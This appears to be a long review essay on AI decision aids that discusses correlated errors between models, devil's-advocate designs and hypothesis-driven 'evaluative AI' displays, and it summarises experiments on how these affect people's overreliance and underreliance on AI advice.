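The two AIs were both wrong on the same 22.4% of questions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 16%, so their mistakes overlapped, but the teams still had many differing answers to choose between. The teams' final answers were more accurate than if they had picked the correct AI answer every time there was one. This success came partly from the players' own knowledge and partly from combining clues. In 5.5% of cases, the team reached a right answer that neither it nor the AIs had given at first. The organisers had commissioned questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

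When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to an AI's answer 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched 45% of the time, even if one AI was right. As players learned which systems to trust, their rate of picking the right AI in these disagreements rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Lu and colleagues' participants couldn't learn this way because they never found out whether an opinion had been right.

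Agreement did the most damage when an AI repeated a team's own mistake. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases overall, but in 64.5% when one of the AIs gave the same wrong answer as the team. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. An observer who coded the teams' reasons found that they cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of their decisions to revise an answer, and that all of these revisions were correct. Revisions that follow agreement can't always be correct, though, since teams sometimes gave up correct answers when both AIs were wrong.

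### When agreement deserves weight

A second source is most likely to improve judgement when it is about as accurate as the first, it fails on different cases, and the user can work out which of the two is right. The trivia players came close to meeting these conditions. The hurried readers in Lu and colleagues' study did not, and a second opinion mostly lowered their reliance on the AI. If two sources share most of their errors, a user gains little from hearing both and may become more confident in a mistake. Three copies of one LLM are the extreme case, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that confident errors also recurred across models from different providers more often than chance would explain.

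Lee and Lee suggest showing users whether the AIs share tools or evidence. A designer can also run both sources on cases with known answers and count the mistakes they share. When nobody knows the answers, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In an example with 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement in ten. In six of those, they also accept the true one, so the check finds the error. In the other four, they reject the true one, which looks the same as agreement on a correct answer.

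## The AI as devil's advocate

When a second AI repeats the first one's mistake, the user has no reason to check the answer again. A devil's advocate would give her one, because it argues against an answer even if it would give the same answer itself. The name comes from a post the Catholic Church created in 1587, whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood.

Designers have to decide what the AI will oppose. It can challenge its own recommendation or another AI's, so a doctor who sees "atopic dermatitis" also sees reasons to doubt it. It can challenge the user's first answer, so a doctor who chose Lyme disease sees the evidence against it. In a team, it can challenge the majority view. The choice matters because an AI, a doctor and a team may be wrong at different rates. If the doctor is usually right, most objections to her answers will be misplaced.

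### Mistakes that a threshold misses

Bansal and colleagues proposed the role in 2021, after their adaptive display failed to improve accuracy. They suggested that the AI explain its doubts even when it agrees with the person, perhaps in a conversation to avoid overloading her.

The adaptive display did not help when the AI was confidently wrong, and a display that appears only on disagreement does not help when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Neither would help with a confident mistake that the person shares, but a devil's advocate would challenge it.

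An AI devil's advocate would also challenge many right answers. Suppose a doctor and a classifier each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent. They agree on 68 questions and are right on 64 of those. Challenging every agreed answer would improve overall accuracy only if the percentage-point gain in accuracy on the four shared mistakes were more than 16 times the loss on the 64 right answers. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would agree on 84 questions and be wrong on 12 of those, so the gain would have to be more than six times the loss.

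Constant opposition also tells the user nothing about which answers are wrong. By Bayes' rule,

Odds of a mistake after an objection = odds before × Pr(objection if the answer is wrong) / Pr(objection if the answer is right)

A devil's advocate always objects, whether the first AI is right or wrong, so its objection doesn't change the odds that the first AI is wrong. By contrast, in the earlier example of two AIs with 80% accuracy and independent errors, the second AI's disagreement raised the chance that the first was wrong from 20% to 50%.

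Defenders of the role can reply that an objection may help even when it isn't a warning sign. It could make the doctor look at the rash again and notice something she had missed, and the argument may be more convincing when the answer is wrong. If objections help in these ways, we would expect people to correct many wrong answers and abandon few right ones, whereas if constant objections only make people warier, we would expect them to abandon right and wrong answers at similar rates.

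### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists studied devil's advocates in human groups long before anyone gave the role to an AI. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each experiment compared someone who sincerely disagreed with the group to someone assigned to disagree, and the two dissenters used the same scripted arguments.

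In the first experiment, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. All of them favoured a low amount. The messages they saw from the others were scripted, and in two of the three conditions one person argued for a high amount, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

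In the second experiment, published in 2001, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. The dissenter worked for the researchers and typed the same comments in every condition. In three versions, the researchers asked her to play devil's advocate, and participants knew that she believed her arguments, knew that she didn't, or had no information about her views. None of these versions significantly changed the number or quality of the solutions, even when participants knew she believed her arguments. With a sincere dissenter who had no assigned role, participants suggested more solutions and more creative ones.

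Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. They can't change that person's mind, so they don't engage in the same way. She also gives this explanation in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*.

Neither experiment measured whether people reached a correct decision. Studies of group performance have found more benefit, partly because they compared devil's advocates with no opposition instead of sincere opposition. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improved on relying on an expert's proposal. Dialectical inquiry is a structured debate in which someone attacks a plan and also proposes a rival one. But *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective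 Responses* describes earlier results on the two methods as conflicting. That experiment compared them with an expert's advice by asking people to propose alternative strategies and recommendations for a company.

In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, each team's members held different pieces of the relevant information. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more emotional conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

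An AI that always objects is like the person Nemeth assigned to disagree, since users know it would have objected no matter what. A second model whose prediction happens to differ is closer to a sincere dissenter, because its prediction matches the first model's in other cases.

### Recommender, analyser or devil's advocate

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a devil's advocate with two other roles for an AI. The 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people in a pilot did correctly about 80% of the time. Some participants worked with an AI that was right on 18 of the 20 items (90%), and others with one that was right on 13 (65%). The researchers told each participant how accurate their AI was.

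Participants answered each question alone, saw one of three displays, and then gave a final answer. LIME supplied the highlighted words in all three:

- The recommender gave the AI's best guess, with words for and against it.
- The analyser gave words for and against every category and marked two categories as likely, but recommended neither.
- The devil's advocate gave only words against the participant's own answer and marked one other category to consider.

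Suppose a participant chose "business" and the AI's best guess was "politics". The devil's advocate would show words that counted against "business" and presumably mark "politics". If the AI's best guess was also "business", it would still show words against "business" and mark some other category. The two screens have the same layout, so the participant could tell them apart only by judging how strong the highlighted evidence was.

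If her first answers were right on 16 items and wrong on four, most of the objections would be misplaced. If the objections led her to correct 30% of her wrong answers and change 10% of her right ones, she would gain 1.2 correct answers and lose 1.6.

The table gives the significant differences, along with the main findings on user experience.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
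|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Higher with the recommender than with the analyser (*p* < 0.001) or devil's advocate (*p* < 0.05) | Higher with the analyser than with the devil's advocate (*p* < 0.001) |
| Overreliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyser (*p* < 0.01) | Lower with the analyser (*p* < 0.001) and devil's advocate (*p* < 0.05) than with the recommender |
| Underreliance | Lower with the recommender than with the analyser (*p* < 0.01) or devil's advocate (*p* < 0.001) | Higher with the devil's advocate |
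| User experience | Devil's advocate more demanding and complex than the analyser; more trust and satisfaction with the recommender and analyser | Most sense of control with the analyser; more engagement with it than with the devil's advocate |

Ma and colleagues counted any wrong final answer as overreliance if the AI was wrong, even when the person had not chosen the AI's answer, and as underreliance if the AI was right. Their two measures are therefore people's error rates in the two situations, and can be used in the formula for gains and losses. With the less accurate AI, a sceptical display has to gain only about 1.9 points where the AI is wrong for each point it loses where the AI is right to break even. These conditions favour a devil's advocate, but people still did significantly worse with it than with the analyser. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance,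 as we would expect if constant objections mainly make people warier.

One result gives some support for a second look. With the less accurate AI, people shown the devil's advocate did better than those shown the recommender on items where both their first answer and the AI's were wrong. These include the shared mistakes that Bansal and colleagues' proposal could catch. But people shown the analyser had the same advantage, even though it did not object to every answer, and the researchers did not test these differences for significance because the samples were too small.

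The evidence about the more accurate AI is even thinner on overreliance, because that AI was wrong on only two items. The accuracy results also don't fully support the claim that a weak AI should analyse instead of recommending, because the analyser's advantage over the recommender was not significant. The analyser did reduce overreliance, though.

Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, regardless of which AI they had. Ma and colleagues suggest using it where overreliance would be especially dangerous, and letting the AI switch from recommending to analysing when its confidence is low. Switching based on confidence would bring back the original problem, because the AI would again present a confident mistake as a plain recommendation.

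Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* that such a simple task may miss some of what matters in real decisions. A news item of a few lines also gives people little new to find on a second look.

### LLMs that challenge a group

Groups have more to reconsider than individuals do, because members can respond to one another as well as to an objection. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had 350 people in 120 small groups predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Members made their own predictions, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case in a text chat and then voted.

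In most groups, an LLM (GPT-3.5, much weaker than current models) joined the chat as devil's advocate. It opposed either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. A static version posted three short criticisms at the start. An interactive version responded only to messages that argued for the position it was assigned to oppose.

Only the interactive version that opposed the AI significantly improved accuracy over groups with no devil's advocate. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, *p* = 0.047), or at most about seven percentage points. The researchers compared four versions with these control groups, so this result would not be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

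Members of these groups also wrote about 198 more words, and their reliance on the AI's correct predictions did not fall significantly. These findings fit the second-look account better than the news-item results do. But no version significantly changed how often groups followed wrong predictions, so it isn't clear that the extra discussion helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

The experiment also favoured scepticism. The researchers had left Black defendants with few previous crimes out of the AI's training data, and the AI was right on only 37.5% of those cases and 62.5% of the others. Groups saw equal numbers from four sets of defendants, so the AI's average accuracy was about 56%. At that accuracy, the gain needs to be only 1.3 times the loss to break even.

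The improvement came mainly from defendants similar to those in the training data, not from the ones the AI judged least accurately. The interactive LLM had the AI's prediction but no information about the gap in the training data. A static version showed one group the question "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?", where RiskComp was the AI's name. The question was useful, but the group had no way to check the answer.

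Groups with the interactive version that opposed the AI were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 among people without a devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused discomfort. Some participants lost patience when the LLM repeated itself.

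Opposing the majority had no significant effect. The LLM's arguments may not have been persuasive enough, or they may have discouraged people from talking. Discussions were shorter when the interactive version opposed the majority than when it opposed the AI.

### Speaking for a junior colleague

A group may also include someone who sincerely disagrees but is afraid to speak. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets such a person send a private message to an LLM, which rewords it and posts it as its own opinion. The LLM posts about once every eight messages and makes its own counterargument if nobody has written to it, so other members can't tell whether a person is behind any particular objection.

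In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the system with 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". They gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one, and told them that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. The AI made its own counterarguments in every group, and in half of them it could also relay the junior's messages, which the seniors did not know.

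| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own arguments, partly because they no longer felt like the only person who disagreed. A junior quoted in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) described the same relief. Juniors were less satisfied when the AI relayed their messages and they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

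This fits Nemeth's finding that the same arguments have less effect when they seem to come from someone playing a part. The junior's dissent was sincere, but the system removed every sign of that. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI's objections led to better decisions. The objections did make the discussion more pleasant for the junior.

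### Objecting only when there is a reason

A designer can make objections more informative by limiting them to situations where a mistake is more likely. Srinivasan and Thomason showed counter-explanations only when a user's trust was high, which worked better than showing them every time. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, triggered objections when a group agreed early.

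In the experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate. Quick agreement was therefore a sign that members had not shared what they knew. After each message, an LLM scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative, and it intervened if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. The score for arguing for an alternative rose when members agreed quickly without exploring other options. The LLM was not told which candidate was best.

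All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without the LLM and 56.5% of groups with it (*p* = 0.009). Most participants with the LLM saw at least one devil's-advocate message, but they usually saw summaries too, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the objections contributed. Groups with the LLM were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Because Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, some of the improvement may have come from members resolving disagreements at the end.

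A devil's advocate can also base its objections on weaknesses in the AI's own explanation. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) criticises systems that use an LLM to turn technical explanations into smooth paragraphs, because the smooth prose can hide flaws in the explanations. It proposes prompting the LLM to challenge the explanation instead. If LIME and a similar program, SHAP, disagree about which feature mattered most in a loan decision, the LLM would report the conflict and suggest reasons for it. It would also point out if a small change in the applicant's details would reverse the decision.

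Objections like these could be more informative than constant opposition, because the two programs disagree only on some cases. They would help users only if the programs disagree more often when the AI's prediction is wrong, which Suh and colleagues did not test. Their paper is a proposal with sample prompts and no experiment, and they say researchers still need to evaluate the prompts. They expect resistance from people used to agreeable chatbots, and suggest starting with simple explanations and gradually introducing harder challenges.

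## Letting the user choose which outcome to examine

A system can wait for the user to name an answer, then show the evidence for it or compare it with the AI's own, whereas a devil's advocate objects whether or not anyone has asked. This could matter most when the user has information that the model lacks. The doctor who knows about her patient's hiking trip, for example, wants to check Lyme disease, even though the classifier ranked it third among possible causes of the rash.

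### One rash, three displays

The simplest design is a list with details behind each entry. The screen shows the top three diagnoses with a line of evidence for each, and the doctor clicks on "Lyme disease" to read more. She spends time only on the diagnosis she cares about. But she can still see from the order which diagnosis the AI ranks first, and if she suspects one that isn't listed, such as ringworm, she can't open it.

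In a comparison display, the system recommends atopic dermatitis and the doctor enters Lyme disease. The system then explains why it chose atopic dermatitis over Lyme disease, for instance because the skin is dry and the patches lie in the creases of the elbows. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation. It answers the doctor's question, but its purpose is to justify the AI's recommendation. She can't use it to compare Lyme disease with pityriasis rosea.

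A hypothesis-driven display lets the user choose which outcome to examine. For example, a doctor can select Lyme disease and see which findings support it and which count against it. She can do the same for any other diagnosis the model covers, and she decides when to stop. The display doesn't recommend a diagnosis, so if the model is wrong, its mistake can affect her decision only through the evidence it shows.

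### Miller's case against recommendations

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues for hypothesis-driven support by describing two friends who give advice. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, even when unsure, which is how most AI advice works. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives the points for and against it, but never gives an answer. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

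Miller argues that a recommendation gives the doctor a second task. She has to judge what is wrong with her patient and also whether the machine's reasoning is sound. Explanations mostly help with the second task. Studies suggest that experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then look for evidence about each. A recommendation interrupts this process by drawing attention to one answer and taking away the expert's control over which possibilities to examine. Miller concludes that giving people evidence without a recommendation should reduce both overreliance and underreliance, because there is no recommendation to rely on.

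That conclusion assumes that people can resist misleading evidence more easily than a misleading recommendation. It also doesn't follow from the audience's preference, since people often make better decisions with a display other than the one they prefer.

The system Miller sketches gives the user some guidance. Given a photograph of a skin lesion, it highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without ranking them. If the user selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (asymmetry, itching and a recent change of colour). The shortlist resembles a conformal prediction set, but the user can also select a diagnosis to see the reasons for and against it.

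*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a working version. The user uploads a photograph of a lesion and picks one of seven diagnoses. The program then marks features in the image, shows five training images that share each feature, and weights each feature for or against the chosen diagnosis. One version of the program names the features ("regular pigmentation"), while another only numbers them, so users must work out what "Feature 3" is. The program classified lesions about as well as the neural networks it was built on, but the researchers did not test whether it helps people make diagnoses.

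Miller proposes the approach for important, fairly rare decisions made by someone who is accountable and has time to explore. Using it will probably take more effort than reading a recommendation, and people who skip explanations may skip evidence too.

### How weight of evidence works

A system that shows evidence for and against a diagnosis needs to know how strongly each finding counts. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, used an older statistical measure called weight of evidence. For a finding *e* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

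Weight of evidence = log [Pr(*e* if *h* is true) / Pr(*e* if *h* is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If fever is twice as likely in patients with flu as in patients without it, the weight of fever in favour of flu is log 2, or 0.69 using natural logarithms.

The weights add up, because Bayes' rule becomes a sum when written in logarithms:

Log odds after the evidence = log odds before + total weight of evidence

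Suppose the doctor adds three findings that the classifier couldn't see in the photograph. The percentages here are invented.

| Finding | Patients with Lyme disease | Other patients | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hike in tick country | 60% | 10% | 6 | +1.79 |
| Rash has grown over a week | 80% | 20% | 4 | +1.39 |
| Rash itches | 25% | 75% | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| All three | | | 8 | +2.08 |

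Based on the photograph alone, the probability of Lyme disease was 9%, or odds of 9 to 91. If the findings are independent of one another and of the photograph, they multiply the odds by eight, to 72 to 91, or a probability of 44%. The evidence on the screen would look like a strong case for Lyme disease, but the diagnosis would still probably be wrong. If the initial probability had been 1%, the same evidence would have raised it only to about 7%.

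Weight of evidence leaves out the starting probability on purpose. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people tend to neglect how common a condition is when they see only a final probability. But users who see only the weights must supply the starting probability themselves. When the researchers interviewed ten machine learning practitioners who had used their tool, most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with the idea of starting probabilities.

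The calculation can also compare two named diagnoses, and the user's choice of comparison changes how much the same finding counts. Suppose 95% of patients with atopic dermatitis itch, along with 50% of those with pityriasis rosea. The itching counts strongly against Lyme disease when compared with atopic dermatitis (−1.34), but only about half as much when compared with pityriasis rosea (−0.69). When there are thousands of possible diseases, comparing one with all the rest is not very informative, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest ruling out groups in steps, such as bacterial diseases first and then particular viruses.

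The weights are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If two findings usually occur together, the system has to adjust the second finding's weight to account for the first, or it will count the same evidence twice.

### House prices with no recommendation

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared hypothesis-driven support with ordinary recommendations. In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, including its age, location and quality of construction. One group also saw the AI's answer and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the answer. The hypothesis-driven group could see the evidence for all three prices but got no recommendation.

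Participants divided 100 points among the prices to show how likely they thought each was. The researchers scored these estimates with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives an answer and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
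|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Total time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The hypothesis-driven group had significantly better Brier scores than both other groups and took about as long. Hiding the AI's answer seems to account for the lower overreliance, because the group with unlabelled evidence had equally low overreliance. Evidence for the other prices reduced underreliance, which was 17 points lower in the hypothesis-driven group than in the group with unlabelled evidence. People who weren't told which price the evidence supported often gave up on it and judged from the facts about the house.

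Every group's average Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score a person would get by putting 50% on their answer every time. The reliance figures also imply that people were right on at most 54% of houses when shown the recommendation and at most 61% when shown evidence for every price.

The AI was wrong on six of the 12 houses, so the experiment favoured participants who were sceptical of it. Compared with the recommendation, the hypothesis-driven display lowered overreliance by 20.6 percentage points and raised underreliance by 6.6. Even if every avoided mistake became a correct answer, these changes would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 76% of the time.

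In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new people to explain each choice. On 10 of the 12 houses, people with the hypothesis-driven display mentioned the evidence more than either of the other groups did. Some of them noticed when two prices had similar support and said they were torn, which a single recommendation would not have prompted.

For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. The researchers report that all the participants chose medium, but the actual price was high. Even without a recommendation, anyone who compared the evidence could work out the AI's answer, because the three prices were equally common in the data and the answer was therefore the one with the greatest total weight. The model also treated the six facts as independent. Older houses may differ in construction quality, so it could have counted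 some evidence twice.

### A separate test with incomes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested Miller's proposal with 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each one earned more than the median income. The four were drawn from a pool of 20 individuals, and the AI was right about 15 of the 20. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

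In the group that represented Miller's framework, the evidence for and against a high income stayed hidden until people clicked on it.

| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.154). The groups that had evidence all took significantly longer than those with no AI or only a recommendation, though ratings of mental effort were similar. The experiment did not measure overreliance or underreliance.

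The average score for evidence on request was about three standard errors worse than for the recommendation alone. Kornowicz's test compared ranks, which are less sensitive to extreme scores than averages are. Scores varied most in the on-request group, so a minority who made confident mistakes may have made its average worse. This comparison was made after the results were known, so it is only a reason to doubt that the display helped.

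Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 opened it for every individual. When describing how they had decided, participants in all the AI groups mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics than those with no AI. In the group with no AI, 92% mentioned at least one, compared with 55% of those who could request evidence. Kornowicz suggests that people handed some of the thinking over to the AI even when it recommended nothing.

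### Why the two studies disagree

The difference in the AI's accuracy could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, even if people behaved the same way in both. At 50% accuracy, as in the house experiment, a display that lowers overreliance by 20.6 points and raises underreliance by 6.6 is clearly worthwhile. At 75%, as in the income experiment, the resulting gain and loss in overall accuracy would each be about five points and cancel out.

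The recommendations also differed. Le and colleagues' AI recommended a price without a confidence level. Kornowicz's AI gave a probability, such as 70%, which was what participants had to estimate. Someone who copied it every time would have averaged about 0.178, better than every group except the one that saw only the recommendation. A hypothesis-driven display has to do more to improve on a recommendation that already conveys uncertainty.

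Participants also had less to explore, because an income is either above the median or not. Choosing a hypothesis is more useful with three prices or seven skin diagnoses. Kornowicz's participants had 20 facts to consider instead of six, and they had to ask for the evidence. They each made only four estimates, which makes individual scores noisy. Le and colleagues had no group that worked without AI and no group that saw only a recommendation, so their study doesn't show that hypothesis-driven support beats either.

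### How much evidence people require

Two groups can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. Signal detection theory describes this for yes-or-no judgements with two measures. Sensitivity is how well a person tells "yes" cases from "no" cases, which the earlier estimates for bird photographs expressed as the distance between two bell curves. The decision criterion is how much evidence she needs before she says yes. Both come from her hit rate, *H*, which is how often she says yes when the answer is yes, and her false alarm rate, *F*, which is how often she says yes when the answer is no:

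Sensitivity: *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

Criterion: *c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a rate to a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A criterion of 0 is neutral. A person with a criterion above 0 leans towards no, and a person with one below 0 leans towards yes.

Suppose an analyst matches suspects to evidence with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Her sensitivity is 1.28 and her criterion is 0.64. If her criterion falls by 0.2 and her sensitivity stays the same, she will make 58% of the true matches and 14% of the false ones. If half the cases are true matches, her accuracy rises only from 70% to 72%, but she accuses 40% more innocent people.

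Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such shifts. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words, taken from puzzles with deliberately misleading words, and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. Participants did ten trials with feedback and ten without, and four of the five groups had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time.

| Type of help | Criterion compared with no AI |
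|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence and alternatives, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the conditions. But all three kinds of recommendation significantly lowered the amount of evidence people required before they said a theme was present. This threshold fell about as much for people who could explore alternatives as for people who saw only a recommendation. Adding an "explore other answers" panel below a recommendation may therefore not reduce the recommendation's influence.

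The evidence that hypothesis-driven support avoids the shift is weaker. The estimated effect was −0.09 with a standard error of 0.06, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.21 to +0.03. That range includes the effects of two of the displays with recommendations.

The shift also may not have been harmful. The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say a theme was present, and recommendations moved them closer to neutral. This would be a problem for the analyst if a false accusation is much worse than a missed suspect, but an improvement for a doctor screening for a dangerous disease. People may also just have followed an AI that found themes more often than they did.

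Participants took 48.5 seconds per decision with the hypothesis-driven display and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation, but were not measurably more accurate with the hypothesis-driven display. Sensitivity improved in every group between the practice and test trials, and most in the hypothesis-driven group, so the extra time may have helped people learn. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ. Benk and Miller take this to mean that expertise offers no protection, but they tested members of the public, not forensic analysts.

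### Predicting the answer a user has in mind

It takes time to ask users for an answer first, and they may not enjoy hearing why the AI's answer is better. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had the system predict the user's likely answer instead (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*). In their medical example, the AI recommends medication A but predicts that the doctor is thinking of medication B. It tells the doctor that B is a common choice with a shorter course of treatment, but that A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs.

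The system works in four steps:

1. One model chooses the AI's answer.
2. Another model, trained on people's unaided decisions, predicts the answer that a typical person would give.
3. A program finds where the two answers differ and which is better on each point.
4. An LLM turns those differences into a short explanation.

The researchers tested it on 628 people, who picked the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility. According to the system, many people would choose resistance training, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned help, then five more alone to test what they had learned. The simulated AI was right on 71.4% of the questions.

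| Explanation | Accuracy with help | Overreliance | Later accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with random answer | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with user's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

(The last column is adjusted for how well people did before they had any help.)

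People learned significantly more from the contrast with a predicted answer than from reasons for the AI's choice alone (*p* = 0.02), and their accuracy while using the AI did not differ significantly. The contrast is shorter to read because it leaves out everything the two exercises have in common, and it addresses what the reader probably has wrong. The benefit was larger for people who scored high on open-mindedness. The final test came immediately afterwards, so how long the learning lasts is unknown.

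Using the person's real answer had no measurable advantage over predicting it. Participants in the real-answer group chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's choice was better. They felt less competent and less in control than those who saw a predicted answer, and they did not learn significantly more than people who saw only reasons for the AI's choice.

None of the contrasts significantly reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help answered correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions alone. These mistakes were hard to catch because whenever the AI chose wrongly, the alternative beside it was also wrong, and the explanation presented the AI's choice as the better of the two. Even an accurate comparison of the two exercises could therefore lead someone to a wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using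 contrasts when the AI is confident, and testing what happens when the alternative is the better choice.

### When users examine only what they favour

A user who chooses which outcome to examine can also avoid evidence that might change her mind. The doctor may read the evidence for Lyme disease, such as the hike and the growing rash, and never look at pityriasis rosea. Showing only supporting evidence would make this worse, since most plausible diagnoses have some.

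Starting with a favourite can work if the user then looks for evidence against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists working out what was going wrong during an operation. The best quickly settled on an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. A hypothesis-driven display supports the best trainees' strategy if it shows the evidence against a diagnosis as prominently as the evidence for it. Kornowicz's participants had separate buttons for evidence for and against, and most who used them opened both within a few seconds. But they were judging strangers' incomes and had no stake in the answer, unlike a doctor who has already told a patient what she suspects.

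Busy experts may not test their first idea unless something challenges it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians had a short time to decide whether each of 12 simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When they saw an AI summary of the patient's condition followed by a recommendation, their odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98).

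Clinicians gave about half of their first answers before hearing the physical exam findings, and they changed only 11% of their answers. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that people used the summary to confirm what they already thought, whereas a conflicting recommendation made them stop and reconsider. One emergency doctor said that even a wrong recommendation was useful for this reason. But the two AI displays did not differ significantly. The recommendations also can't account for the whole advantage, because answers that clinicians settled on before any recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% with the summary alone. The summary didn't let clinicians choose a hypothesis either, so a more interactive display might have challenged them more.

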